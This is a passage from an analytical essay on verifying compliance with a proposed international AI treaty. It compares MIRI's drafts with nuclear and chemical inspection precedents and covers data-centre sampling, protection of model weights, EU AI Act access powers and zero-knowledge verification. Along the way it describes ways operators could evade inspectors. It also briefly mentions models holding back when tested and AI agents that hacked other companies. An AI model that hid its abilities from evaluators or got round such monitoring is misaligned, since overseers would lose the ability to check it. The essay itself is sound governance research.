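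Brazil and the agency therefore considered the checks sufficient. Critics replied that inspectors who can't see a centrifuge can't independently estimate how much enrichment it can do, and so can't calculate how quickly the plant could produce material for a bomb if Brazil expelled the inspectors. Some suspected that Brazil was hiding foreign technology rather than its own invention. Others worried that Iran, then under investigation, would ask for the same panels.

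The disagreement was partly about what the inspections were for. The panels hid the plant's potential but did little to prevent inspectors from tracking declared uranium, and the IAEA has not reported any diversion from Resende. The case also provides little evidence about undeclared activity elsewhere in Brazil, because the agency draws the wider conclusion that a country has no undeclared nuclear material only when an Additional Protocol is in force.

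### Iran's samples from Parchin

Parchin is a military complex south-east of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large explosives chamber in a building there around 2000 and had used it for experiments relevant to nuclear weapons. Iran denied this, and in early 2012 it refused the agency's request to visit the building. Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and altering the building.

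In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a confidential arrangement for the Parchin military site. That September, Iranian technicians took swipe samples inside a building there, wiping surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. No inspector was in the room, and the IAEA reportedly watched by camera. On 20 September, the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, and his head of safeguards entered the building and found it recently renovated and empty of equipment.

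The agency maintained that the technicians had taken the samples from places of interest to it and that it could confirm the samples were authentic. On 2 December 2015 it reported two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It found that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives. It also concluded that the building work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Two weeks later its Board of Governors closed the investigation into Iran's past weapons work.

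Critics, some of them former inspectors, objected to letting a suspected state collect the evidence. The standard safeguards agreement allows something similar at declared plants, where the operator takes samples while inspectors watch and obtain duplicates. But an inspector in the room can notice a drain or a fresh patch of paint and ask for a wipe sample there, which is harder to do through a camera. A state might also cite Parchin as a precedent for keeping inspectors outside.

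The critics were probably right about the precedent, but the three years of building work seem to have harmed the inspection more than the choice of who took the swipe samples. Even an unrestricted inspector in September 2015 would have been swiping new surfaces. Both problems would be worse in a data centre. Operators could erase the evidence in minutes, and a technician who exported a computer log on the inspectors' behalf could edit it first, which is much easier than forging a swipe sample.

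### What the MIRI drafts provide

Both MIRI drafts would put inspectors inside data centres for far longer than a challenge inspection lasts. Article VII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for continuous on-site verification of total chip use at every declared cluster. Its first paragraph allows methods including in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare what work their chips are doing, and the inspectorate may repeat some of that work to check the declaration. The aim, stated in the second paragraph, is to ensure that nobody uses the chips for prohibited activities such as large-scale training.

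If these methods can't provide enough assurance, the third paragraph requires the operator to switch the chips off and the inspectorate to keep verifying that they stay off. A state that covers something under the CWC must give inspectors other evidence, but if that evidence is poor, they can only report the fact. Under the MIRI drafts, the state could keep its secret but would lose the use of the hardware. For a site with 32,000 H100s, that means about $1 billion of idle chips at the drafters' 2025 prices. Few companies would accept that to protect a trade secret, though a government might for a short time.

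The fourth paragraph lets the inspectorate restrict the speed of the connections between chips, the rate at which the chips calculate, or the numerical precision they use. Scher and colleagues explain that training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables can serve users but can't effectively train a large model together. An inspector can check a cable without reading the data that passes through it. The drafters present this paragraph as an aid to verification, but it may also be the most useful provision in Article VII for protecting secrets. It would become less useful if engineers learned to train large models over slow connections, which is one reason to take seriously the drafts' restrictions on research into distributed training.

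Under Article V(1)(a), states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computer hardware, apart from equipment that supports the chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this with the START I treaty, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors would not confuse the two. Separation would also protect secrets, because inspectors have less reason to enter a building full of payroll records and ordinary databases, though someone would still have to check that it contained no AI chips. Storage would stay with the AI chips as supporting equipment, and it may hold model weights and customer data. Scher and colleagues say that separation is not strictly necessary and might not be desirable, since many data centres now mix the two kinds of hardware.

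Neither draft contains a managed-access procedure. Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant. This limits what inspectors do with information they already have, but it doesn't give the inspected state a right to cover equipment, clear a desk or offer other evidence in place of entry. The report draft suggests giving foreign inspectors less physical access at sites sensitive for national security, but it doesn't describe how that would work and has no comparable provision for ordinary companies.

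The bracketed notes in Articles II to X of the report draft are fairly specific about what the unwritten annexes should cover, such as the definition of an AI chip, the monitoring of chip factories and the destruction of old chips. None of them mentions limits on what inspectors see, though the missing procedure might still appear in one of the annexes. A note to Article VII does say that the methods would have to be secure and, when possible, narrow in scope, so the drafters have considered the problem but have not written a rule for it.

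A state that signed either draft would therefore not know how much access it had accepted. In the book draft, the inspectorate can also change the methods under Articles VII and X after the state has signed, with a majority vote of the Executive Council. For example, it might start with cameras that cover only the doors and later extend them to the desks, even if the inspected state objects.

The older treaties fill in such details through agreements for particular sites. At declared chemical facilities with such an agreement, inspectors get unimpeded access within the boundaries it sets. The IAEA negotiates subsidiary arrangements with each state, which should take effect within 90 days of the main agreement. These name the strategic points in each plant, the places where inspectors can obtain the information they need. Until the two sides agree on those points, inspectors checking the state's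 first declaration may go to any location where the declaration indicates there is nuclear material. Afterwards, routine inspections are limited to the strategic points and the records, so a state with secrets to protect has a good reason to finish the negotiations quickly. An AI treaty could likewise give inspectors broad access to declared clusters until the operator and the inspectorate agree on something narrower.

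Continuous verification also needs different protections from those used during a short visit. Staff can put away their papers and log off for the few days of a CWC inspection, but not for years. As a precedent for a permanent presence, the drafters cite the United States' Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, so the example shows that industry can tolerate constant supervision, but not that it would accept foreign inspectors. The American monitors at Votkinsk were foreign, but they could not enter the factory, although they could weigh and scan departing vehicles. A data centre with resident inspectors inside would need permanent walls, separate corridors and cameras with a fixed field of view.

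### A plan for one data centre

Suppose a company operates a declared data centre with 1,000 racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers. Each rack holds four servers with eight H100 chips each, for a total of 32,000 chips. The company may run existing models for its customers but may not train new ones. It wants to hide its customers' names, a cooling system of its own design, and the software that divides work among the chips.

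The company and the inspectorate should agree on a plan well before the first visit. Under IAEA guidance, states should identify places that may need managed access before inspectors go there. *Subsidiary arrangements*, a rule on IAEA visits in the US Code of Federal Regulations, lets a location's owner ask the government to negotiate managed-access procedures for it with the IAEA. The owner needs to be involved because a government official may not know which equipment would reveal a trade secret.

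The company's staff would start by clearing papers and whiteboards from the inspectors' route and turning off the screens along it. They would cover labels with customers' names and put panels around the cooling equipment. Chip serial numbers, network sockets and power meters would stay visible because the inspectors need them. Staff might also take any photographs themselves, with an inspector choosing the subject and both sides checking the picture before it leaves the building.

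The inspectors would then count every rack and compare the total with the floor plan. They would note the number and speed of the network cables leaving each rack, and read the electricity meters for the halls. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the whole site could draw about 40 megawatts. Fifty undeclared racks behind a false wall would add another 2 megawatts, or 5 per cent. Inspectors could detect this from the meters without opening a door, as long as the normal load was steady enough for the difference to stand out.

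To check the chips, the inspectors would open 60 racks at random and compare the serial numbers with the register that both MIRI drafts require. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory, but warn that a chip's appearance does not reliably show what it can do. Neither side must be able to control the draw. If the racks are numbered from 000 to 999, each side can write down a number in secret. They then reveal both numbers, add them and use the last three digits of the sum.

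A technician from the company would open each rack, following the IAEA's rule that inspectors do not operate a facility themselves. At 20 minutes a rack, one team would need 20 hours. If the company objected to opening a rack, perhaps because it contains a prototype, it could instead open one of the four servers, show the rack from the end of the aisle, or switch it off and let the inspectors seal it. Until one of these options satisfied the inspectors, they should treat the rack as a possible violation. Otherwise, the company could refuse whenever the draw landed on a rack containing something it wanted to hide.

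### How many racks to open

Let *f* be the share of racks that break the rules and *n* the number that inspectors open at random. Each opened rack has a probability of 1 − *f* of complying, so the probability that all of them comply is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 50 of the 1,000 racks break the rules, *f* is 0.05. With 60 openings, 0.95^60 is about 0.046, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. Random selection protects secrets well because the company reveals only 6 per cent of its racks. It still has to keep all of them within the rules, because it can't predict which ones the inspectors will open.

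The result depends heavily on how large a violation inspectors are trying to find. The table applies the formula to four cases. The training times assume the chips run at half their rated speed.

| Racks that break the rules | H100s in them | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of a find with 60 openings | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 7 | 99.8% | 29 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 15 | 95% | 59 |
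| 20 | 640 | 37 | 70% | 149 |
| 10 | 320 | 73 | 45% | 299 |

A cheat who uses fewer racks is harder to catch but needs more time. Inspectors who are on site permanently can use that time to open 60 newly drawn racks each week. After five weeks they would have opened about 300 and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten bad racks. The 73-day run would then be about half finished. Each week's sample would expose no more than 6 per cent of the site. A team on a single visit would need nearly 100 hours to open 299 racks at 20 minutes each, which is longer than a CWC challenge inspection may last without the state's agreement.

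The formula assumes that each draw is independent, as though the inspectors might open the same rack twice. Because they wouldn't, the true chance in the main example is slightly higher, at about 96 per cent. Two other assumptions matter more. The list of racks must be complete, because a draw can never select a rack in a hidden room. The operator must also be unable to change a rack between the draw and the opening. Swapping 32 chips takes a while, but software can move a running job to another rack in minutes, so the operator would have to freeze the chosen racks as soon as they were drawn.

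The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise a violation whenever they open a rack that contains one. If they recognise it with probability *d*, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. With 50 bad racks, 60 openings and inspectors who recognise a violation half the time, the chance drops from 95 to 78 per cent. If the violation leaves no visible trace, *d* is zero, and inspectors would not find it even if they opened all 1,000 racks.

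### Why the outside of a server reveals so little

For much of what an AI treaty would ban, *d* is close to zero. A specialist can estimate a good deal about a centrifuge's performance from its length, width and materials, which is why Brazil covered its machines. A centrifuge also has one function, and the pipes around it partly show how the operator is using it. A rack of H100s looks the same whether the operator is using it to answer customers' questions, model the weather or train a forbidden model.

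The thresholds in the MIRI drafts make this harder still. The drafts would allow a training run of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP with approval but ban one of 1.1 × 10^24. Both runs could use the same chips, cables and code, and the second would take only about a fifth longer. An inspector who opened the rack during one of them could not tell which it was.

By opening racks, inspectors can detect hardware violations, such as unregistered chips, broken seals, or fast cables where the inspectorate allows only slow ones. The limits in Article VII(4) are valuable because they let inspectors answer part of the software question by checking hardware. If the cables are too slow for large-scale training, inspectors can rule out most of what they fear without knowing what the software is doing. But a site with permission to train models needs fast cables, so inspectors there would have to observe the work itself.

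Measurements of power and network traffic can help inspectors distinguish training from inference. The chips in a large training run tend to calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, while inference follows the less regular demand from customers. An hourly power reading would show only how busy the site was. Thousands of readings a second could show the rhythm of training, but they might also let a specialist estimate the size of the model or how efficiently the company trains it. An operator could try to disguise the rhythm by giving the chips extra work. The inspectorate would then want more detailed measurements, which would also reveal more about honest operators.

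## Access to model weights, training code and data

If inspectors can't tell from the chips and cables what a data centre is computing, they can ask to see the training code, data and model weights. Both MIRI drafts entitle them to all three. The weights are the hardest to share safely, because anyone who copies them has the whole model.

Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights has the finished product and only needs to rent chips to run it. By contrast, after A. Q. Khan took stolen centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, Pakistani engineers still needed years to enrich uranium with them. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal the theft as it could with missing uranium. The nearest substitute is a log of who opened which file. It is weaker evidence because computers read the weights constantly in ordinary use, and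 the developer's log doesn't record what happens to a copy on somebody else's machine.

### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out of the building at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. Over a link capped at 1 megabit per second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

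A model trained under the treaty would be smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. A run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would produce a model with about 91 billion weights, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. The table compares the model's size with the sizes of other things that might leave a site. It assumes 10 megabytes of code, 3 kilobytes per test answer and four bytes of text per token.

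| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 10 megabytes | A hundredth of a second | 80 seconds |
| 10,000 answers to an inspector's test | 30 megabytes | Under a tenth of a second | 4 minutes |
| Model trained at the 10^24 limit | 91 gigabytes | 73 seconds | 8 days |
| Model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Training text for a 10^24 run | 7.3 terabytes | 1.6 hours | 1.9 years |

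A cap on the link's data rate would hardly slow inspectors, who could put 10,000 questions to the model and receive the answers within minutes. It would delay the theft of a very large model by months, long enough for somebody to notice a connection running at full capacity day and night. It would give much less protection to a model of the size the treaty allows, which a thief could copy in eight days, or in four by storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality. It would not protect code, which is small enough to copy quickly even over a capped link.

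The cap also has to cover every way data can leave the site, including the fast connection a developer needs to back up its models to another site and portable drives that employees could carry out.

### What a developer must disclose before training

Article IV(2) of the report draft covers every training run above 10^22 FLOP in any member state. Before the run starts, the state must send the CTB a report that includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. The same subparagraph then describes a more limited procedure, in which CTB staff get supervised access to the data, and that access is logged and protected against copying. They may review data and code at the training site or through a CTB-approved secure channel.

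If the report literally had to include all the data, the CTB would receive several terabytes, and the protections against copying would come too late. Scher and colleagues presumably mean that the state must make the data available. The book draft's *Article IV* is clearer, since it requires the report to include the code but not the data, which staff see only under supervision.

One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 10,000 years to read 1.8 trillion tokens, so inspectors would have to draw samples and run searches. A random sample of a thousand documents would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from any given category that makes up 0.3 per cent of the collection. Searches are riskier for the owner than random samples because the inspector chooses the words. A search for the name of a general or a drug company could find exactly the records that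 an intelligence service or a competitor would want. The log should therefore record each search, and someone on the owner's side should read it. Neither draft specifies who supervises the access.

The report draft is stricter about approval than the book draft. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the training site, check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the CTB, and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the text sets no deadline for their decision. Under the book draft, silence from the ISIA counts as approval after 30 days, but the agency can extend that period any number of times, and the state can only appeal.

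This would affect some very small projects. A Brazilian university that wanted to rent 16 H100s for slightly more than a week, at a cost of roughly $7,000 at typical 2025 prices, would have to show its code to officials of both powers. The CTB could spare some of these projects, since Article IV(4) lets it presume approval for medical technology and other uses it considers safe.

Limits on cables and drives do little to protect code, so its protection depends mostly on who reads it. The report draft sends officials of the two countries whose companies have the most to learn from each other, although a treaty could instead send reviewers from countries without a leading AI developer. A possible defense of the draft's choice is that neither power would trust anyone else to check the other, and that the whitelist limits what reviewers could learn, because a run that uses only approved techniques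 should contain few unknown inventions. Reviewers would still see the settings, the mix of data and the order of the training stages, which can take a developer many expensive experiments to find.

### The ban on removing data and the duty to hand over checkpoints

Article IV(2)(c) of the report draft bars inspectors from taking electronic storage devices or data out of the training facility. The next subparagraph requires the state to give the CTB checkpoints on request, including the final model. The developer may therefore have to send out the model itself, even though an inspector can't leave with a file of measurements. The book draft has the same checkpoint requirement but contains no ban on removing anything.

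The two rules are technically compatible because the ban applies to inspectors, while the duty applies to the state, which could deliver the checkpoint itself through a channel it trusts. But the ban would then protect little except code and data, since the weights would already be elsewhere. "Provide" could instead mean "make available", so that CTB staff would test the checkpoint where it is. That would be a better rule, but it is hard to reconcile with Article XIII, which allows evaluations at the CTB's own facilities.

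The drafts' stated purposes mostly don't require inspectors to take a copy of the model. For example, Article IV(2)(e) lets the CTB pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrisome capabilities or behaviour. Testing for these requires running the unfinished model, and the developer's site has plenty of hardware for that.

A copy of the weights also would not show whether the developer had stayed below the FLOP limit, because weights do not record the computation that produced them. A developer that trained the 91-billion-weight model on twice as much text would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, double the limit, and the file would be the same size. Inspectors have to get the total from the code, the training logs and the chips. Checkpoints can help if inspectors repeat part of the training and compare the results, but they could also do that on site.

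The duty also applies to fine-tuned models, because both drafts count fine-tuning as training. For a model that uses all its trillion weights on every token, fine-tuning on about 1.7 billion tokens would reach the 10^22 threshold. A company that fine-tuned a closed model from before the treaty past that threshold would have to hand over the new version on request, and with it nearly everything of value in the original. Since nobody could lawfully train these older models again, their owners would have a strong reason to keep any fine-tuning below the threshold, or to avoid it altogether.

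A bracketed note leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. To reconcile the two rules, the annex should make testing on the developer's premises the default. It should allow a checkpoint to leave the premises only for a stated reason, such as evidence that the developer has tampered with the test machine, and only if someone other than the inspector requesting it approves. It should also limit how many checkpoints can leave, since a 12-day run that saves its weights every hour produces nearly 290, and inspectors could learn most of what they need from a few.

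Inspectors would also need to confirm that the model they are shown is the one the training run produced. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The annex would have to specify what equipment inspectors may bring and whether they must leave it behind, since a test computer that has held the weights could still contain a copy. It would also need rules for any checkpoint that leaves the site, covering encryption, the deletion date and who pays if the file leaks.

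### Who may test a finished model

Article XIII covers evaluations and is almost identical in the two drafts. The inspectorate may require tests of any model produced by declared training, and uses the results to judge whether the treaty's thresholds need revision. Its officials run the tests at its own facilities or at a monitored cluster. Other governments may learn which tests took place, and the inspectorate may give them a summary of the results. Under the book draft's *Article XIII*, parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. The report draft keeps that sentence unchanged.

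The parties are states, but companies train most models, so it is unclear how the sentence applies. On a strict reading, the US government would need permission to examine a Californian company's model, and the company could give the Chinese government access without asking the US government. The drafters probably meant to treat a state and its companies as one. They also don't define access, which can't include ordinary use, because anyone can put questions to a public chatbot.

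The same wording gives weaker protection in the report draft. Article X(4)(b) requires the CTB to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, which could include a checkpoint it holds. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on models overrides the general rule on information, but the council deciding the question would initially consist of those two governments. The annex could avoid the dispute with one line excluding weights from what the CTB passes on.

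Under a further exception in both versions, the inspectorate may share detailed information with governments or the public if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. "May be necessary" is a low bar, and one official decides whether it is met. The text doesn't exclude weights here either, though the exception is very unlikely to have been meant to cover publishing a dangerous model. In the report draft, either the United States or China could veto the decision if it heard in time.

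Article XIII also leaves out some of the models that most deserve testing. One reason Scher and colleagues give for the reviews is that a new way of prompting might make an old AI perform much better. But if nobody trains an old model further, it never goes through declared training, so the inspectorate would have no right under this article to test it.

The drafters cite START I as a precedent. Under that treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged recordings of the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights, so each side learned how the other's missiles performed without receiving one. The precedent supports sharing a model's test results but not handing over the model itself.

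### Examining secrets on the owner's premises

Nuclear safeguards have a rule that fits this problem better than anything in the MIRI drafts. Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency may require only the information it needs. If a state regards a plant's design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine it on the state's own premises. The state doesn't have to send the documents, provided they remain available there for further examination.

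Under paragraph 8, the state decides which information is particularly sensitive, and the agency must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The report draft permits on-site review of data and code but doesn't specify who chooses it, and it has no such provision for checkpoints. An AI treaty could adopt paragraph 8 almost unchanged, letting a state insist that testing take place on its premises as long as it kept the weights available for more tests.

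Model weights are harder to keep available for repeat inspection than design drawings. IAEA inspectors can compare a drawing with the plant, which will still be there next year, but a developer could replace a weights file with a weaker version overnight. The state would have to keep a sealed copy of the file, and inspectors would need its digital fingerprint to recognise it. They would also need a test server that the developer can't alter, because a company running the test on its own machines could secretly send the questions to a different model.

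### What the European Commission can demand

European Union law already lets a public body demand the weights of foreign companies' models. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its provider complies with the Act when documents have not settled the question. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Commission to request access through an API (an interface through which programs send the model queries) or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusal.

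*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for access under Article 92. It lists API access, internal access, source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Article 92 itself doesn't mention weights. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can reach, and possibly more, but the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

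The regulation takes the opposite approach to the MIRI drafts on logging. In those drafts, logs record what inspectors open, which protects the owner. Under the regulation, the Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Logs could let the provider read the test questions and train its next model to pass, but without any logs it can't show later that an evaluator copied its weights.

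A meter that counted how much data left the test room, without recording its contents, would partly satisfy both sides. The answers to 10,000 questions take up about 30 megabytes, while a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte, more than 30,000 times as much. The meter would therefore expose the theft of a whole model without revealing anything about the questions. It wouldn't stop an evaluator from taking code, which would be hard to tell from test answers by size alone.

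Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies the law to respect a provider's trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can appoint outside experts, who have the same duties. It must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but can't refuse one, whereas under the MIRI drafts the team for a challenge inspection needs the inspected state's approval.

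The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It first used them to demand that leading developers supply information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

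Access can also come late. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). An inspectorate trying to catch a dangerous model during training couldn't wait that long. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would shorten the wait. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this would only be a first step, because access to a model doesn't reveal how the developer decided what counts as safe or when to stop testing.

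The Commission can demand so much because a company that refuses could lose access to the European market. A treaty inspectorate couldn't bar a company from a market, but under both MIRI drafts it could deny a training run if the developer didn't give its staff enough access to the data, which may be just as serious for the developer. The larger difference is that companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, while neither MIRI draft gives them a court in which to challenge the inspectorate.

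### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding members, but only "if technically feasible". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any six could unlock the model together. The aim is to stop the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes and half of the computing capacity, from taking the model for itself.

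Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1970s. The simplest way is to encrypt the weights with a single secret number, the key, and split the key instead of the terabyte. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, for example *y* = 42 + 7*x*, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing about where the line crosses the axis. Two points fix the line and reveal the 42. For six of nine holders, a curve with five powers of *x* takes the place of the line:

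*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve, but with only five, *k* could still be any value. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that the points give no hint of the key's size.

Splitting the key among the six founders works much better for a model in storage than for one in constant use. Chips normally need the weights in readable form, so the founders have to unlock them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine at that moment could keep a copy. Forethought also proposes giving all the founders kill switches at the data centres, which could stop a country from running the model there but couldn't retrieve a copy already taken elsewhere.

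Inspectors would rarely open a stored checkpoint. The developer's home state, a rival state and the inspectorate could each hold one share of the key. If opening the file took all three shares, the home state could keep it shut, even to hide a violation. If it took two, the rival and the inspectorate could open it without the home state's consent. In the report draft, however, the United States and China can each veto the CTB's decisions, so either could stop the CTB from using its share. A file from an American developer would then stay closed unless the United States agreed, whether opening it took two shares or three.

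### Four levels of access

The drafts and the European rules allow access ranging from a few questions over a network to a permanent copy. The table lists four levels, from least to most exposure.

| Access | What inspectors can establish | What they can't establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries over a network | That the model can do what it does in the test | That it lacks an ability, or which model is answering | Its answers, which in very large numbers could help train an imitation |
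| Supervised testing on site | What it can do without its safety filters, and that it matches the recorded checkpoint | That the results are honest, unless inspectors control the test server | The model's size and structure |
| Testing at the inspectorate | The same, on machines and with questions hidden from the developer | That no copy remains afterwards | The weights, in transit and during the test |
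| A copy held by the inspectorate | The same, plus how the model performs under methods invented later | That nobody has copied the copy | The weights, for as long as the inspectorate keeps them |

A test that reveals a dangerous capability is informative at any level of access. If a model writes a working cyberattack when an inspector asks for one over the network, the inspector knows it has that ability without seeing the weights. Inspectors have reason to want more access when a model refuses, because the model may lack the ability, a filter may be blocking the answer, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. On site, inspectors could remove the filter, train the model briefly to see what it can be made to do, and examine its internal workings. This corresponds roughly to the "grey or white box" access in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield and colleagues.

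The main advantage of moving the model to the inspectorate is that the developer no longer controls the machines or sees the inspectors' questions, but a sealed server at the developer's site could provide much of the same assurance. Moving the model is also riskier for the developer, who can never confirm that the inspectorate kept no copy.

Keeping a permanent copy of a model could help inspectors determine whether a suspicious model they find later was built from it. The copy also preserves evidence if the developer deletes its own files. But the inspectorate would gradually collect closed models from every developer in the treaty, and a single break-in could expose them all.

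Inspectors can't determine how much computation went into a model, or whether the developer has another it hasn't declared, from any level of access to the model itself. Those are the main things they need to verify under a treaty based on FLOP limits, which weakens the case for letting them take the weights off site. Supervised testing on site seems the better default, with a sealed copy of the model kept in a locked room at the developer's premises for later tests. The developer could still destroy that copy, but inspectors would find the broken seal.

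## Checking compliance without seeing the secret

Inspectors learn something about the model even when they test it under supervision on the owner's premises. Nuclear arms control has a stricter method called an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret but shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Several research groups want to build one for data centres, and a single line in Article VII of the MIRI report draft would allow for it.

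### Testing a warhead behind a barrier

The United States and Russia have limited their deployed warheads by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to show that the object in a closed container really is a warhead. Measuring the object's radiation could show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design. With an information barrier, a computer inside a closed box analyses the measurement and displays only a green or red light. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such checks from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The checks tested only whether the object contained plutonium, whether it held at least a minimum mass, and whether the mix of isotopes fell within agreed limits.

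Both the host and the inspector have to trust the box that checks the warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explain that the host must first satisfy itself that the box reveals no secrets. The inspector must then confirm that the box works as designed, because it usually stays with the host between visits. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* reports fears that the inspector could use the electronics to extract data, and that the host could rig them so that a harmless object passes as a warhead. A simpler box eases both fears but makes the test weaker. For example, if the box checks for a minimum mass of plutonium, a host that knows the minimum knows exactly how much it can remove without turning the light red.

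Glaser and Goldston, of Princeton, and Barak, a computer scientist, proposed avoiding the secret measurement. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob examines nine pairs, finds that they match, and concludes that the tenth probably does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the two buckets now have equal totals, the bags held equal numbers of marbles. Bob can count the totals, but he can't work out how many marbles came from the bags.

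The fuller version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), replaces the marbles with neutrons. The host fires neutrons through an object at an array of detectors, which would normally record something like an X-ray image. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 1,800 neutrons reach one detector, and the two sides have agreed that every detector should end at 5,000. The host preloads that detector with 3,200. If the object matches, all the detectors end near 5,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture. If somebody has removed plutonium, perhaps 2,300 neutrons get through and the detector ends at 5,500. Chance typically moves a count of 5,000 by about 70, so the inspector would notice the extra 500.

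A dishonest host might prepare a preload to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded array to use on the test object and which to use on a reference warhead. A cheating host then has an even chance of being caught in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. To escape detection for five rounds, a cheat would have to guess right every time, a chance of one in 32.

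In the first simulations, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated the comparison on real objects. The detectors contained no electronics, which are the most suspicious part of the box.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found the late choice valuable but doubted other parts of the protocol. They point out that the protocol proves only that objects are alike, so if the reference object is an empty container, a whole arsenal of empty containers will pass. Inspectors therefore need a warhead they already trust, perhaps one they have watched come off a deployed missile, and must keep track of it between visits. A failed test also leaks information,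 because the picture is no longer blank. If the neutron source didn't fire at all, the inspector would see the entire negative.

### The same idea in a data centre

An AI inspectorate could use a similar procedure. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes one in detail, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, propose much the same structure. In outline:

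1. While the data centre works normally, a device on its network cables turns the traffic into digital fingerprints. The inspectorate gets the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data.
2. The operator declares what the traffic was, for example a customer's question and the model's reply.
3. Inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed cluster, a small group of computers cut off from every outside network. The cluster checks the data against the fingerprint, repeats the declared computation and compares the outputs.
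5. Only a match or a mismatch comes out.

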